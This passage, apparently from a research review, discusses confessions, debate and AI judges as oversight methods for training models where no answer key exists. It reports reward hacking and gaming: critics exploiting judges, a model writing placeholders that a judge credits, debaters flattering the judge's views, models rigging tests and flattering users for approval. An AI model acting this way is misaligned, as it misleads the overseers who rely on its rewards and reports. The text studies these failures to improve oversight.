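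Both methods train the weights that also produce ordinary answers, so in theory they could make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training only a small add-on to produce the honest reports, and switching it off while the model answers.

### Errors the model hasn't noticed

A confession can reveal only what the model can detect. Confessions could still help with some of the failures described earlier, such as when reasoning models identified that a question lacked necessary information and then answered it anyway.

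Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) conclude in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* that training models to predict their own accuracy may not teach them to detect errors they make confidently. They trained ten open models to predict whether their answers to factual multiple-choice questions would be correct. The predictions followed the models' real accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others. A model that names the same wrong capital every time would therefore predict that it is right.

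If that model is asked to confess its mistakes, it may sincerely report none. A grader who accepts the report rewards sincerity but misses the error. Rejecting the report trains the model to find its errors, but the grader needs an answer key to do this, as with confidence scoring. A model that has misread a grieving user's mood may also sincerely report no mistakes, and in that case there is no answer key.

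Models may also be unable to observe their own internal states. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. This limitation would matter less for confessions about visible actions. A model can reread its own code to report that it rigged a test, but it would need introspection to report why it chose a flattering phrase.

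### Debate when someone holds the answer

Judges can also get help from outside the model that wrote the answer. In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers, or one model criticises another's answer, before a judge decides. Most experiments use questions with known answers, hidden from the judge, so researchers can check whether the judge was right.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model supplies the reward. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, and the judge read the critic's objections before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and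 the critic 0.25.

Without the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high much longer. Training on the real answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. Avoiding the decline is more valuable than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

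The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and it won on almost every problem. Limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

Debate has helped people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Pooling judgements also helped, as weighted group votes reached 65.3% accuracy.

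The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) may partly explain these results. It found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether debate between models helps also depends on the type of question. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compared 19 published results. Debate helped, often by 8 to 16 percentage points, when critics could test a claim against objective evidence, for instance by running code. When checking required subjective judgement, the results were mixed or negative, because critics invented faults and the other model accepted them. Debate may therefore be more useful for extending objective checks than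 for replacing them.

### Judging without a key

Some experiments that look open-ended still give the judge an answer to compare against. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. The judges saw the abstract of a published paper on the same question and rewarded only ideas that matched the paper's method. A single judge was easy to trick. The model wrote placeholders such as "... the answer part ...", and the judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning and credited the model with it.

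Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two models that discussed whether an idea matched the published one and a third that decided. On 177 cases labelled by experts, the share of deserved rewards rose from 85% to 100%. However, the researchers had used the same cases to refine their judges, so the new system may do worse on others. Even a brilliant idea would receive no reward if it differed from the published one.

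In an earlier experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*) had models debate 145 moral and opinion questions with no hidden correct answer. Debaters who had read a description of the judge often abandoned their original position for one the judge seemed likely to hold. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. The judge, also a model, tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was arguing, which suggests that its prior views mattered a great deal.

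The debaters won more often when defending a position they already held. The researchers see this as evidence for debate, which relies on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's prior view as clearer and more relevant. Rewarding wins could therefore train different behaviour from rewarding good arguments, and without an answer key nobody can say which would be better.

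Critiques can also improve a draft directly. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained one model to criticise drafts and another to write and revise them. A judge model scored each critique by whether it identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed it, and whether the revision reduced that weakness. The team then trained the writing model to favour its successful revisions over its first drafts. Its score on WritingBench rose from 72.3 to 76.7. Models supplied both the training reward and the benchmark scores, so the gain may partly reflect preferences those models share.

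The closest test to tact treats one person's preference as the correct answer. For *AttuneBench* (2026), people had emotional conversations with a model and recorded their reactions at each turn. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed other people two replies, asked which they preferred, and compared their choice with the recorded preference. Without help, the majority choice in groups of three matched it 46.1% of the time. The figure was 50.2% when Claude Sonnet suggested answers with reasons, and 44.7% when Gemini divided the task into smaller parts. These differences are too small to show clearly whether either kind of help had an effect. Claude Sonnet's own choice matched 53.4% of the time, so neither people's choices nor the model's were a good guide to a stranger's preference.

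The same project found a more worrying effect across eight sets of tasks, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw Sonnet's suggestions were right 20.6% of the time. On questions Sonnet got right, groups who saw the suggestions were 7.3 points more accurate. Overall accuracy barely differed, so the average alone would have hidden that people corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes, and those corrections are what make human judges useful. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the difference, and neither form of help was a debate.

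A critique may have a similar effect on how people rate a whole piece of work. In a tiny trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, but the ratings made after reading the critique varied much less. The critique may have drawn attention to facts that everyone should have considered, or it may just have anchored the ratings.

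In the large-scale pilot described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), however, most reviewers who responded to a survey said that AI reviews hadn't changed their evaluation. They may have been influenced without realizing it.

When experts stop disagreeing, information can be lost. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a review comment was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Some of this gap arises because significance had three possible ratings and correctness had two. Still, experts evidently differ over what matters in a paper, and if they all read the same critique, they may adopt its author's judgment instead of forming their own.

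### Cost, gaming and whose judgement counts

Constitution training is probably the easiest of these methods to extend to new situations, since a model can generate the data. It teaches the model its writers' values, with the model's own interpretation filling in what the text leaves open. But when another reward favors violating the constitution, the model can find a reading of the text that permits the violation.

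Confessions need an extra report and a grader for each answer. They only reveal where the model fell short of a standard it already had, so they don't teach it anyone's idea of a good answer. A model can game them by denying any failure the grader can't detect.

Assisted judging requires the most resources. Kenton and colleagues needed a critique and eight votes for each solution, used about half of each training batch for the critic, and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. The judge's prior beliefs decide many close cases, and whoever writes the critique influences the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that dividing a hard task into easier parts doesn't solve this, because the parts still require judgement. Showing raters what happened next adds information, but only when the outcome is known in time.

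According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using debate or similar oversight methods in production.

### Why objective checks are worth keeping

A program that compares a number with an answer key uses almost no compute and returns the same result every time. Kenton and colleagues had to average eight votes from their judge because it was inconsistent, and training with the real answers still produced the most accurate model.

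Written criteria can also be inspected. Researchers discovered that the medical rubrics put 90% of their weight on including things by reading the criteria and counting them. The same preference can go unnoticed for years in a judge's overall ratings. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) is much more explicit, defining harassment in more than 300 lines so that annotators decide borderline cases by the document rather than by their prior beliefs. Someone who disagrees with a decision can point to the line it was based on.

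Objective checks are also harder to influence with flattery. Praising users could earn GPT-4o a thumbs-up, but a test suite returns the same result whether or not praise accompanies the code. Models can still cheat the tests, as those trained by Khursheed and colleagues did, but fixing a faulty test once someone finds the flaw is much easier than making a judge less susceptible to charm.

Answer keys are also the best way to find out whether a judge can be trusted. Kenton and colleagues knew that the model had learned to fool their judge only because they had kept the correct answers. A developer training on open-ended requests could mix in questions with known answers and track how often the judge gets them right. A judge who is reliable on mathematics might still be a poor judge of tact, so these hidden questions should be as similar as possible to the open-ended requests. For tact, they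 could include conversations where the person concerned has already said which reply they preferred.
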